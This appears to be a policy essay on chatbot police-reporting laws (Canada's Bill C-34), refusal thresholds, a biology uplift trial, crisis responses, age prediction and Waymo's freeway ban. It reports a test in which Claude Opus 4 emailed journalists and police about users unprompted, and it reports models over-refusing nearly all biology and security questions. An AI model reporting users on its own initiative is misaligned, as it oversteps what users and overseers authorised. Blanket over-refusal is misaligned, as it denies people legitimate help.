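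Laidlaw wants a reporting provision to be "on the table", and she thinks the police should investigate a real concern about safety even when the threat isn't imminent. She worries about how to draft a law that covers such concerns without covering every passing suspicion. She said that in 2021 Canada considered requiring reports to the police, but dropped the idea after significant pushback.

Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, argues in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* that making chatbot companies liable for what they fail to report would encourage them to watch their users more closely. He also doubts that such a rule would stop at chatbots, because technology companies handle nearly everything people write, including emails, texts and stored documents. He would first require companies to disclose their standards for escalating a case and the number of reports they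 make each year. It bothers him that Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, had to call executives to a meeting to learn what OpenAI's policy was.

Geist also accepts that the government should develop uniform requirements if the disclosed standards prove too strict. That puts him closer to Eby than the title of his article suggests, since they differ mainly over how much the public should know before Parliament sets a threshold. He is less convincing when he argues that people should judge OpenAI by whether it followed its own process, because a company can faithfully follow a bad process. Disclosure helps only if someone who reads the criteria can change them.

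An independent body would address the complaint about self-interest, but Diab thinks the deeper problem would remain, because the body would still depend on companies scanning private conversations and would still receive only fragments of information. The objection to scanning is weakened by the fact that OpenAI already scans conversations without any legal duty to do so. The objection about fragments holds only if the body can't consult other records. Access to those records would make it both more accurate and more intrusive, so supporters need to say which records it could consult.

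Voluntary agreements are faster than legislation. Within a month of the shooting, according to Diab, OpenAI had assured Solomon that it would re-examine past cases under its new protocols. Canada could not have passed a law requiring that by early March. But OpenAI has no legal obligation to keep the promise or to tell anyone what the re-examination found.

### Canada's Bill C-34

The Canadian government has chosen disclosure for now and put off deciding whether to require reports to the police. It introduced *Bill C-34* (House of Commons of Canada, 2026) on 10 June. Most of the bill concerns social media and children, but one division covers chatbots, presumably including ChatGPT, that can simulate a sustained human-like relationship and have more users than a number the cabinet will set.

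Under Section 51, when a user expresses suicidal thoughts, or an intention to self-harm or to do something that could kill or seriously injure somebody, the chatbot must immediately interrupt the conversation and direct the user to crisis services. Those services have to suit the situation, be available at that moment and let the user talk to a human being, so a helpline that closes at night wouldn't be enough. This could help someone who is frightened by their own thoughts, but it offers little protection against someone who has made up their mind and closes the window. The man in Winnipeg might not trigger the requirement, because he never stated an intention.

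Under section 58, the company must give a new regulator a "digital safety plan". The plan must include the criteria and processes, "if any", that the company uses to decide whether to notify the police of a risk that someone will kill or seriously injure another person. A company with no criteria can comply by saying so. If it has notified the police, it must also give the number of notifications, the name of each agency and the circumstances. The public version of the plan must omit the circumstances and may omit confidential commercial or technical information, so a company might try to withhold its criteria as confidential. The public should normally still learn the number of notifications and which agencies received them. That is more than OpenAI disclosed in October, when it gave only a rounded total.

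Section 58 does not require companies to call the police. Section 17 orders the regulator to issue guidelines on when companies should notify the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the national force. The guidelines must cover content that gives "reasonable grounds to suspect that there is a risk" of death or serious injury. This test is looser than OpenAI's because it omits the word "imminent". The regulator must first consult the RCMP and the federal Privacy Commissioner, and must give the Commissioner its reasons if it rejects a recommendation. Companies could ignore the guidelines without breaking the law, but their safety plans would show how their own criteria differed.

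The bill postpones the decision on whether to require companies to notify the police. The responsible minister must start a review within three years of the law taking effect, and the resulting report must recommend whether to impose this duty. The minister has up to a year after the review ends to present the report, so Parliament might wait four years or more for the recommendation.

A duty to report to the police could also arise sooner under section 52, which requires companies to take "any measures" that the regulator prescribes for situations in which a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone. Read literally, "any measures" could include a report to the police. The separate review suggests that the drafters didn't mean this, but the text doesn't rule it out. The requirement to answer the Privacy Commissioner's recommendations doesn't extend to regulations under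 section 52. Members of Parliament could settle the question by adding a sentence to the text.

#### The Digital Safety Commission

The regulator would be the Digital Safety Commission of Canada. The cabinet would appoint its three to five full-time members. It could summon witnesses, send inspectors and order companies to comply. Employees could complain to it in confidence about their company's safety measures. Under such a law, the OpenAI reviewers who wanted to call the police could have taken their concerns about the policy to the Commission, though the bill doesn't set it up to act on individual threats. Diab mentions commentators who want a "digital safety commission" of trained threat assessors to sort cases before the police see them, which the Commission in the bill would not do.

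The regulator would also take time to set up. *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (Geist, 2026) quotes Jacob Mantle, a Conservative member of Parliament, who told the House that by the government's own estimates the regulator would need 12 to 18 months or more to start issuing rules or guidance.

A company that violates the law could face a penalty of up to C$10 million or 3% of its global revenue, whichever is greater, and each day of a continuing violation counts as a separate violation. Defying a Commission order is an offence with a maximum fine of C$20 million or 5% of global revenue. A company can defend itself by showing that it took proper care. A company could face these penalties for hiding its referral numbers or failing to build the crisis interruption, but not for failing to report a dangerous user, unless the Commission had made reporting compulsory.

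#### Privacy objections and progress in Parliament

Most privacy complaints about the bill concern age checks, which adults would face too. OpenMedia's *Fix Bill C-34*, a campaign letter from a Canadian digital rights group, also asks Parliament to strengthen the Commission's independence. That request matters for police referrals because the Commission would write the guidelines for them.

The chatbot provisions also raise privacy problems. Under section 12, companies need not proactively search for harmful content, but a chatbot can't interrupt a user who expresses a violent intention unless software checks what every user writes. Conversations that reach the Commission count as confidential under section 114 only if the company has agreed with the user to keep them confidential, and the Commission can disclose even confidential conversations if it finds that disclosure is in the public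 interest. The bill also gives chatbot users no right to learn that a company has reported them.

A full reporting duty would probably face a harder constitutional test. The Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), a statement on how the bill affects rights, explains that a law authorising a search must intrude on privacy no more than reasonably necessary. If the law compels a company to report a conversation, the government has to defend the intrusion, whereas a company that volunteers one can say that it made its own choice.

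The bill is now before the House of Commons heritage committee. MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) reported on 5 December that the committee had one day of public testimony left and would consider amendments in the new year. Marc Miller, the minister responsible, has said he is "open to amendments", and the government's majority lets it decide which ones pass. The main disputes are over a ban on social media accounts for under-16s and the definition of hateful content, so the provisions on police referrals could become law without much scrutiny.

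### The United States and Europe

Van Dort writes that no American federal law requires a company to report a credible threat of violence. State legislators working on chatbots have focused mainly on other dangers. In *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker*, Gluck and Fryc (2026) counted 98 chatbot bills in 34 states by 18 March. Their table of the 18 bills that had advanced furthest includes a code for emergency reports to the police, but none of those bills has that code.

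The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1988* (2026) describes the version of a California chatbot bill that the committee considered in April. It applied when a user made a statement that reasonably indicated an intent or desire to harm themselves or others. After the first such statement, the user would get a warning and the number of a crisis line. After a second within 72 hours, the chatbot would have to stop talking until a human moderator had read the exchange and decided what to do. Each company would write its own policy for that decision. The policy could include notifying the authorities but didn't have to. Unlike section 51 of the Canadian bill, this version guarantees that a person looks at the case, but it also leaves someone in distress without a reply until a moderator responds. A later version was renamed the Preventing AI User Self Endangerment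 Act, which emphasizes users who may harm themselves.

Article 18 of the European Union's Digital Services Act already requires online platforms to inform the authorities promptly when they become aware of content that suggests a serious threat to someone's life or safety. Van Dort takes this as evidence that companies could adjust to a similar American rule. But legislators wrote the article with services that host users' posts in mind, and it is less clear how far it applies to private conversations with a chatbot.

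### Whether the AI should make the report itself

All of these designs assume that people at a company decide whether to contact the police, but a chatbot that can send email could contact them on its own. In 2025, Anthropic tested its Claude Opus 4 model in artificial scenarios. The model sometimes emailed journalists and law enforcement about apparent wrongdoing by its users when it had the tools to do so and instructions to act boldly.

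An AI system could report a threat within seconds, at any hour, and regardless of a company's commercial interests. But it has no more context than a human reviewer, and often less, and someone could easily swat another person by typing a false confession into their account. It would also be hard to hold anyone responsible for a bad report that no person had chosen to make.

The developers' published rules oppose having models make such reports on their own initiative. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, released in January 2026, tells the model to rule out unauthorised reports to outsiders for now, on the grounds that its judgement isn't yet good enough and society has no arrangements for handling such reports. OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec forbids the company's models from adopting law enforcement as a goal of their own. Neither rule stops a company from running separate software that flags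 conversations for its staff. But if OpenAI encrypts conversations as planned, it will have to decide how much that software may do before a person sees anything.

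## When a chatbot should refuse, warn or end a conversation

A chatbot has to reply to a message within seconds, usually without any person reading the exchange and long before anyone considers a police referral. Besides answering or refusing, it can warn the user or end the conversation.

Suppose a user asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix. The chatbot can answer fully, naming the products and explaining the chemistry. It can also give a partial answer that names them and explains what to do after breathing the fumes, but leaves out anything that would help someone produce more gas. It can warn the user that the conversation is close to breaking the rules, or refer them to help, such as a poison centre or a crisis line. It can end the chat, though the user can normally open another. The company can also pause the account, which temporarily blocks everything the user does there,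 including work unrelated to chemistry.

A mistake does much more harm to a harmless user at the severe end of this range. A parent who gets the partial answer has probably lost nothing they needed, but if their account is paused, they lose a tool they may rely on every day. A company can therefore give partial answers on fairly weak suspicion, but it should require much better evidence before it pauses an account.

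### How one cut-off trades two kinds of error

Many chatbots have a classifier that scores how dangerous each request is and blocks those that score above a cut-off. In the invented example below, a chatbot receives a million questions about a sensitive area of chemistry, and 100 of them come from people who intend harm.

| Refuse when the score is at least | Harmful requests answered, out of 100 | Harmless requests refused, out of 999,900 |
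|---|---|---|
| 90 | 40 | 1,000 |
| 70 | 15 | 10,000 |
| 50 | 5 | 50,000 |
| 30 | 1 | 200,000 |

*All numbers are invented.*

Each step down the table stops fewer harmful answers and causes more wrongful refusals. Lowering the cut-off from 90 to 70 stops 25 harmful answers and causes 9,000 wrongful refusals, or 360 for each harmful answer stopped. Lowering it from 50 to 30 causes 37,500 for each one. Whether that many wrongful refusals are justified depends on how much harm the answer could do. They would be absurd for questions about fireworks but might be reasonable for questions about nerve agents.

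The table also overstates how well the classifier works, because it treats every request as a single attempt. Someone determined can rephrase a question until it scores below the cut-off, as the Tumbler Ridge killer did when she repeated prompts that ChatGPT had refused. A student with a chemistry assignment is more likely to give up. A better classifier can reduce both kinds of error at once, but with any given classifier the company has to choose one of the trade-offs in the table.

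### Dangerous knowledge

Questions about biology and computer security are hard to filter because their wording often reveals little about who is asking. A hospital IT manager who wants to know how criminals exploit a flaw in the hospital's software needs much the same explanation as the criminals do. A vaccine researcher and a would-be bioterrorist could both ask how to grow a virus in cells.

The reasoning behind the cut-off for police referrals applies here too. If p is the probability that the person asking intends harm, G the good an answer does for a legitimate user, and H the harm it adds if the user is malicious, then answering does more good than harm on average when p < G/(G + H). If H is a million times G, the chatbot should answer only when fewer than about one asker in a million is malicious.

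H includes only the marginal risk, the risk an AI system adds to what would exist without it. If anyone could find the same instructions online in an afternoon, H is small, however frightening the subject. Estimating H requires comparing people who have a chatbot with people who have only the internet.

#### A trial in a real laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) made that comparison with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had very little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet plus the leading chatbots from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts.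 Nobody taught them the techniques or gave them protocols, and they had to pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

The five tasks modelled building a virus from its genetic sequence, with a virus that laboratories commonly use to carry genes. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with chatbots (5.2%) and five people without them (6.6%) completed all three, a difference that was not significant.

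The chatbots may still have helped. Only nine people finished the core tasks, far fewer than the researchers had planned for, and at those success rates the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Participants with chatbots were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, and 68.8% of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others. When Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks after the fact, they estimated that chatbots made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The best reading is that the chatbots helped modestly, but the data are also compatible with no benefit.

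Supporters of looser filters can fairly cite the trial. It removed the classifiers and gave participants two months in a stocked laboratory, but almost all of them failed. A filter that blocks thousands of biology students to keep such people from using a chatbot may prevent very little. The trial also shows why strong scores on written biology tests can mislead. Both groups rated YouTube their most helpful resource, probably because a video can show how to handle cells in a way that text can't.

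But the result doesn't establish what the models of late 2026 can do. Participants had access to models such as Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5, and got GPT-5 only for about the last two weeks. Those models frequently produced wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong reagents, and a more capable model could correct such mistakes even if users' lab skills stayed the same. People have also had another year of practice with chatbots. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. Their participants were also beginners, and someone with partial training might gain more.

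Participants in the trial didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the separate tasks into one project, so even those who succeeded were a long way from making a weapon.

#### Error rates in 2026

Developers publish test results for a new model in a document called a system card. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, the company treats the model as having capabilities relevant to making known chemical or biological weapons, but not novel ones. Developers use capability thresholds like this one to decide on safeguards. Anthropic reports that the model "rarely over-refused benign requests". It gave slightly fewer harmless responses to single questions than its predecessor, mainly because of requests about illegal substances. In longer conversations, it did better than its predecessor on biological weapons and worse on tracking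 and surveillance.

The trade-off is clearest in Anthropic's tests of Opus 5.5 as an agent, a system that carries out tasks instead of only answering. Without the extra safeguards Anthropic adds for the public, the model helped with benign and dual-use security tasks more often than any other model in the comparison, but it also refused malicious ones the least often. Anthropic may have made the model more useful to defenders partly by making it less likely to refuse anyone.

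A chatbot can have a low overall rate of wrongful refusals but a very high rate in a particular subject. In June, Anthropic reported "very low rates of over-refusal" for Claude Fable 5 on topics such as its usage policy and users' wellbeing. But Vals AI, a company that tests models on economically useful work, reported that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology and security questions, according to DeepLearning.AI's article *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*. Evaluators also found that it refused about 35% of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a set of long tasks with checkable outcomes. Most of these refusals were presumably false positives, since benchmark questions are not attacks.

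When Fable 5's safeguards triggered, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, could answer instead. This is a sensible compromise because it still helps harmless scientists while limiting attackers to the weaker model. But on Agents' Last Exam, the switch appeared in a separate log rather than in the reply. A researcher who doesn't notice it may trust the answer too much, or blame Fable 5 for Opus 4.8's mistakes.

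Anthropic has since adjusted the filters. It reports that Fable 5.1, released in September, produced fewer false positives than Fable 5 did at launch, but that its classifiers would still block some benign requests "out of an abundance of caution". The classifiers also triggered more readily than those on Claude Opus 5. The company has chosen a row low in the table for a subject where it thinks a mistake could do great harm, and says it is working to improve the classifier.

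#### Access for vetted users

A company can set different cut-offs for different users by checking who is asking. Anthropic offers the same model to the general public as Fable 5.1 and, with fewer restrictions, to vetted users as Mythos 5.1. Vetting lowers p in the formula above. Suppose H is a million times G, one in 100,000 members of the public who ask a certain question is malicious, and vetting cuts this to one in ten million. The company should then refuse the public and answer the vetted group, even though the question and answer are the same.

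This is probably the best available arrangement for the most dangerous material, but it favours people with institutions behind them. A self-taught researcher who finds flaws in her spare time, or a small clinic recovering from a cyberattack, may have more trouble proving what they do than a security team at a large bank. Attackers can also steal a vetted user's login, and some are already insiders. The FBI concluded that a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001, and he would have passed almost any vetting. So companies still need to monitor vetted accounts.

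### Users in crisis

When someone writes to a chatbot about suicide, the person at risk is usually the user, who may have told no one else. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that about 0.15% of weekly users have conversations that include explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, so that is about 1.2 million people a week. OpenAI called the 0.15% figure an initial estimate that might change materially.

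OpenAI acknowledges that a system that finds a useful share of these conversations will also flag some harmless ones. Such false alarms matter little when the response is a referral to help. Someone researching a novel can ignore a crisis line's number, so a low threshold makes sense. Missing a real crisis is much worse, and it has happened. OpenAI wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* that ChatGPT sometimes produced content the company meant to block, usually because a classifier had underestimated its severity. OpenAI said it was adjusting the thresholds.

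#### Whether to keep talking

A chatbot can refuse to describe a method of suicide without ending the conversation. OpenAI published an example of a good reply to a frightened user who believes that aircraft are inserting thoughts into his mind. ChatGPT disputes the belief, suggests ways to calm down, gives the number of the American crisis line and writes "Let's keep talking."

Research on human care gives some support to this approach. A 2014 review of 13 studies by Dazzi and colleagues found no significant increase in suicidal thoughts among people whom researchers had asked about suicide, so raising the subject doesn't appear to cause such thoughts. In a trial published in 2001, Motto and Bostrom followed 843 patients who had declined further care after a hospital stay for depression or a suicidal crisis. They sent half of them short letters expressing concern, and fewer people in that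 group died by suicide over the first two years. The letters kept up contact with patients, which a chatbot cuts off if it ends the conversation just after someone confides in it. But the letters came from people, and neither study can show that contact with software protects anyone.

There are also serious reasons to end a conversation. A chatbot that is always available can take the place of a friend or a doctor, and OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The replies may also get worse as a conversation goes on. In tests on long conversations chosen to be difficult, OpenAI estimated that its newer models stayed more than 95% reliable, which still leaves up to one failure in 20. When the chatbot is encouraging a delusion or a harmful plan, the user may be safer if the chat ends.

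Experts don't always agree on what a good reply looks like. OpenAI had psychiatrists and psychologists review more than 1,800 responses to serious mental health situations, and they agreed with one another on whether a response was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time. OpenAI reported that a GPT-5 update met the company's own guidelines in 91% of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77%, but some clinicians would have marked the same replies differently.

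The strongest option is to hand the user over to a human before the chat ends, which is close to what section 51 of Canada's Bill C-34 would require. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) also describes offering crisis resources and connecting people with someone they trust. If a user refuses every such offer, continuing carefully seems better than ending the chat, unless the conversation is itself causing harm.

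Improvements don't always carry over from one model to the next. Anthropic found that Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, responded worse than earlier models to some discussions of suicide and self-harm. It largely fixed this on its own website by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. Other companies that build products on the same model write their own system prompts, so their users may not get the fix.

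### OpenAI's changes in late 2026

On 30 October 2026 OpenAI announced tighter limits on violent content. For users of every age, ChatGPT will give less detail about past mass attacks and the people who committed them, even when it is available elsewhere online. ChatGPT will not reconstruct an attack, including the weapons used and how the attacker obtained them, or compare in detail how much harm different attacks did. *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026) reports that people can still ask how an attack affected victims and communities, and how to spot warning signs.

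These limits apply "regardless of a user's age or reason for asking". That seems harsh on historians, journalists and survivors who want to understand what happened to them. The argument for it is that ChatGPT can't verify a reason, and an exception for novelists would invite everyone to claim to be writing a novel. The facts are often easy to find online, so the information alone adds little risk. The rule makes more sense as a way to avoid feeding an obsession, because a chatbot will discuss an attack for hours, answer every follow-up question and adapt the story to the user. A historian who is refused can usually find the facts in a book, and giving vetted researchers broader access would reduce the remaining burden.

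ChatGPT will also be more careful with information that could be misused if a user's recent chats contain warning signs of possible violence, so two people who type the same question may get different replies. This uses more evidence than a single message, and should reduce both kinds of error if the signs are reliable. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) notes that OpenAI didn't define the signs and said it was still working on how to recognise them reliably. Users may not know that an angry message from last week led to a guarded answer.

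ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically when someone appears to be fixating on violence or on seriously harming another person, and OpenAI may pause the account if this happens several times. In December OpenAI presented in-chat warnings and temporary pauses that it had developed with Moonshot, an organisation that works to prevent violent extremism (not the Chinese AI company). A warning gives a harmless user the chance to change course before losing the chat or access to the account, but it may also teach a dangerous user which words to avoid.

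Ending these chats is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's approach to suicide, in which ChatGPT tries to keep the person talking. Some people are at risk of both violence and suicide. Jesse Van Rootselaar killed herself after the Tumbler Ridge shooting, and a user who fantasises about killing others and then dying would fall under both policies. Ending the chat is easier to justify when ChatGPT has been writing violent scenes on request, as it did for her, because the conversation is then part of the problem. When a user describes violent urges and asks for help resisting them, ending the chat could remove the one restraint they had sought out. A pause is worse for that user, since they can't simply open a new chat.

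Teenagers face the strictest limits. According to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026), ChatGPT will withhold practical information about weapons and security systems that could be misused, even when a teenager's question appears harmless. Teenagers can still ask for support or for help in calming a violent situation. The rule is designed to block many harmless questions along with the dangerous ones, so a 16-year-old who hunts with her family may lose some useful answers. But she can ask adults, and most societies already restrict minors' access to weapons without examining each minor's intentions.

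### What age prediction costs adults

To apply stricter rules to teenagers, OpenAI uses software that estimates from signals such as behaviour whether a user is under 18 and keeps reassessing the estimate. When the company is unsure or has incomplete information, it will "default to the under-18 experience", according to OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025). Some adults will therefore be treated as minors, though they can correct the mistake. OpenAI accepts this in order to miss fewer children, who may not know that they need protection.

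In the teen version of ChatGPT, OpenAI restricts graphic content and violent or romantic role-play as well as weapons information, so an adult crime novelist placed in it could lose help with her book. To leave that version, she has to confirm her age through Persona, an outside verification company. Such checks usually require a selfie or an identity document. Most people can do this in a few minutes, but it is an obstacle for someone without documents. It is also a reason to stay away for someone who is using a chatbot to think through an abusive marriage and wants no record with their name on it.

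Even a small error rate would affect many people. If the software mistook a hypothetical 2% of adults for teenagers on a service with 500 million adult users, it would put ten million adults in the teen version. Bot Mutiny notes that OpenAI's October announcement gave no figure for wrongly placed users.

Tech Policy Press' *Teen Safety Is the Price of Admission for OpenAI and Its Peers* questions whether teenagers' safety and privacy have to conflict, and warns that people have used child safety as a pretext for weakening privacy before. Better design can reduce the conflict. For example, a verification company could confirm only that a user is over 18, then delete the document it checked. But someone still has to examine the evidence, and adults who refuse to provide any remain in the teen version.

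Since July 2026, OpenAI has alerted parents with linked accounts when it bans their child over violence, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off*. Parents can lock up a gun or make a doctor's appointment, which a chatbot can't do. However, OpenAI links accounts only with the teenager's permission, so the alerts may miss teenagers with the most to hide.

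In *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, Torney and Radesky support separate versions for minors but want evidence that OpenAI's protections work. For age prediction, the most useful evidence would be the share of teenagers the software mistakes for adults and the share of adults it mistakes for teenagers. A company can always lower one error rate by raising the other, so if it published only the first, a system that treated nearly everyone as a teenager would look successful.

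## How safe a driverless car must be

Outsiders can count a driverless car's crashes, which they can rarely do with a chatbot's mistakes. Waymo's cars crash far less often than human drivers on city streets, but California has still barred them from freeways. Whether the state was right depends on what the crash figures can show and on whether a low average crash rate is enough.

### How Waymo lost access to freeways

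Waymo began offering freeway trips in Los Angeles in November 2025. In April 2026 its cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix six times, five of them on one day, according to the recall report published by NHTSA. The company's Field Safety Committee restricted freeway driving until Waymo had improved the cars' response to closures. On 19 May, the day after seven cars drove between traffic cones in the Bay Area, the committee restricted freeway driving again.

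Waymo then updated its software. According to its recall report, the return to freeways began on 25 June, but *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) reported it on 29 July. The two dates may refer to different stages of the return.

The repair didn't last. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo's later recall documents list eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November. On 5 November, three cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, a car on Interstate 280 came up behind a traffic break, in which highway patrol officers drive slowly across the lanes to hold traffic back. The car briefly drove onto the shoulder to get past, and an officer swerved in front of it to make it slow down, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After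 A Series Of Incidents* (Potter). Three more closed-lane incidents followed on 9 November. Waymo therefore still had cars on freeways four days after the Burlingame incident, whereas in May it had restricted them within a day.

On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) changed Waymo's permits for public service and driverless testing. A DMV spokesperson told KQED (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*) that the incidents had come after "prior restrictions and corrective actions". The department was therefore objecting to the failure of those measures as well as to the hazard. According to a California State Assembly (2026) briefing, it had gained new enforcement tools in April, when it updated its rules on driverless vehicles.

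The DMV has no power outside California, but Waymo also stopped freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Of its 13 operating areas, only those three cities, the Bay Area and Los Angeles County had freeway service, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). City-street rides continue in all 13 areas, at more than half a million trips a week.

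To return to California's freeways, Waymo must give the DMV evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations they are likely to meet there, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). The department will review the evidence and decide whether the cars can return, but it has announced no timetable. Meanwhile, Waymo is testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel.

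Sinkewicz (2026) reported on 21 November, in *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*, that Waymo had issued two more recalls within days of the ban becoming public. Each covers 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole fleet. One is for cars that failed to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand, a fault Waymo had fixed before filing the recall. The other concerns a problem with closed freeway lanes. On 30 November Rivers reported that Waymo was still working on a lasting fix for that problem and was keeping its cars off freeways until it had one.

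### How the human benchmark works

Waymo's figure of 82% fewer injury crashes compares the roughly 180 that involved its cars with the 1,020 or so that it calculates human drivers would have had over the same 271.3 million miles. The first number comes from the crash reports it must file. The second is an estimate, which Waymo builds in four steps:

1. It counts the passenger vehicles in police-reported injury crashes in the counties where it operates, leaving out freeways.
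2. It divides that count by the miles people drove on the same types of road.
3. It raises the result, because NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes never reach the police.
4. It gives more weight to the areas where its own cars drive most.

Waymo counts the vehicles involved in crashes rather than the crashes themselves because, when two human drivers collide, the mileage total used to calculate the crash rate includes both drivers' miles. If it counted that as one crash, human drivers would look about half as dangerous as they are.

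The third step, the correction for underreporting, is the easiest to challenge because reporting habits differ between cities and the 32% is a national estimate. Without it, the human rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, but Waymo's rate would still be about 74% lower, compared with 82% with the correction. The comparisons for airbag deployments and serious injuries don't use this correction, and they show reductions of 82% and 95%.

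Empty cars could also make robotaxis look safer than they are, because a robotaxi on its way to a passenger has nobody inside to hurt. However, its airbags fire whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes that set off airbags fall by about as much as crashes that cause injuries. Waymo can't adjust for time of day. Crash rates are higher late at night, so this could bias the comparison in either direction, depending on when its cars are busiest.

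A subtler bias comes from differences between the vehicles. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, imagine a fleet that beats human drivers only because all its cars have automatic emergency braking, which many older cars lack. The computer could drive worse than a person would in the same car, and the average would not show it. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared insurance claims over 25 million driverless miles with those for human-driven cars. Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than cars of all ages and 90% fewer than recent models, so newer equipment seems to explain little of its advantage.

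Waymo has an interest in the outcome, but it publishes the data outsiders would need to repeat the analysis. The finding that its cars have far fewer injury crashes than the average driver on city streets looks solid.

### Why city streets can't settle freeway safety

Waymo leaves freeways out of its statistical comparison because it has driven too few miles on them. Its breakdown of injury crashes by type shows why readers can't assume the city result holds on freeways.

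| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Front of one vehicle into the rear of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |

About 63% of the injury crashes that Waymo's cars avoided would have been at intersections or involved pedestrians or cyclists. Freeways have few such crashes but many rear-end collisions, where Waymo's advantage is much smaller. Other drivers may have been at fault in many of those 88 crashes, but passengers can suffer neck injuries no matter who is at fault.

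Human drivers are also safer on freeways, so a driverless car has a higher standard to meet there. Koopman and Widen point out that the death rate per mile in Pennsylvania is about five times as high on the most dangerous type of road as on the safest, the Pennsylvania Turnpike. A robotaxi that was five times as safe as human drivers on the most dangerous roads would only match them on the turnpike, unless its own crash rate was also lower there. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) raise a further limitation, that the city figures come from roads Waymo has mapped in advance. A freeway map can become outdated overnight if a construction crew changes the layout.

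Waymo's cars may be safer than human drivers on freeways, since they don't drink, text or fall asleep, but the company hasn't yet published a comparison that shows this.

### How many miles a claim about deaths needs

Road deaths are rare enough that even a dangerous car can go a long way without causing one. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated how far a fleet would have to drive to show that it was safe. They used the American death rate at the time, 1.09 per 100 million miles.

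Suppose that deaths occur independently at a constant rate of r per mile. The chance of having none in n miles is e^(−rn). To be 95% confident that a fleet's true rate is below r, it must drive so far without a death that a fleet with rate r would have managed it only 5% of the time:

e^(−rn) = 0.05

n = −ln(0.05)/r = 2.996/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

Waymo has driven almost exactly that distance, 271.3 million miles, but the formula applies only if nobody has died. At least two people died in 2025 in crashes that involved a driverless Waymo. In San Francisco, a speeding driver ran into a line of stopped cars, one of them an empty Waymo. In Tempe, Arizona, a motorcyclist hit the back of a Waymo, and another vehicle then struck the rider.

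With two deaths, the 2.996 in the formula becomes about 6.30, and the distance rises to about 578 million miles. At Waymo's present mileage, two deaths would mean a rate of about 0.7 per 100 million miles, but the true rate could be as high as 2.3, about twice the human figure. Any further deaths would raise both the distance and the upper limit. The death count alone cannot yet show that Waymo is safer than people.

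If the two deaths are left out because other drivers seem to have caused the crashes, the human benchmark must also leave out every death for which the driver in question wasn't to blame, which would make it much harder to beat. The required distance also depends on the country. Koopman and Widen give more recent rates of one death per 74 million miles in the United States and one per 192 million in the United Kingdom. A fleet with no deaths would need to drive about 222 million miles to beat the American rate and 575 million to beat the British one.

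Waymo agrees that it has too few miles to test for deaths separately, so it groups them with serious injuries. It also points to simulations of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but simulating crashes that people caused can't reveal mistakes that only a machine would make.

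The calculation also treats the fleet as one unchanging driver, although Waymo keeps releasing new software. Kalra and Paddock calculated that estimating a death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles of driving. At four million miles a week, that would take more than 40 years. No company will drive that far on one version, so regulators have to decide without knowing the death rate precisely.

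### Whether a better average is enough

A German government ethics commission argued in 2017 that a state should license automated cars only if they are expected to cause less harm than human drivers. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, and William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, agree that this is necessary but don't think it is enough.

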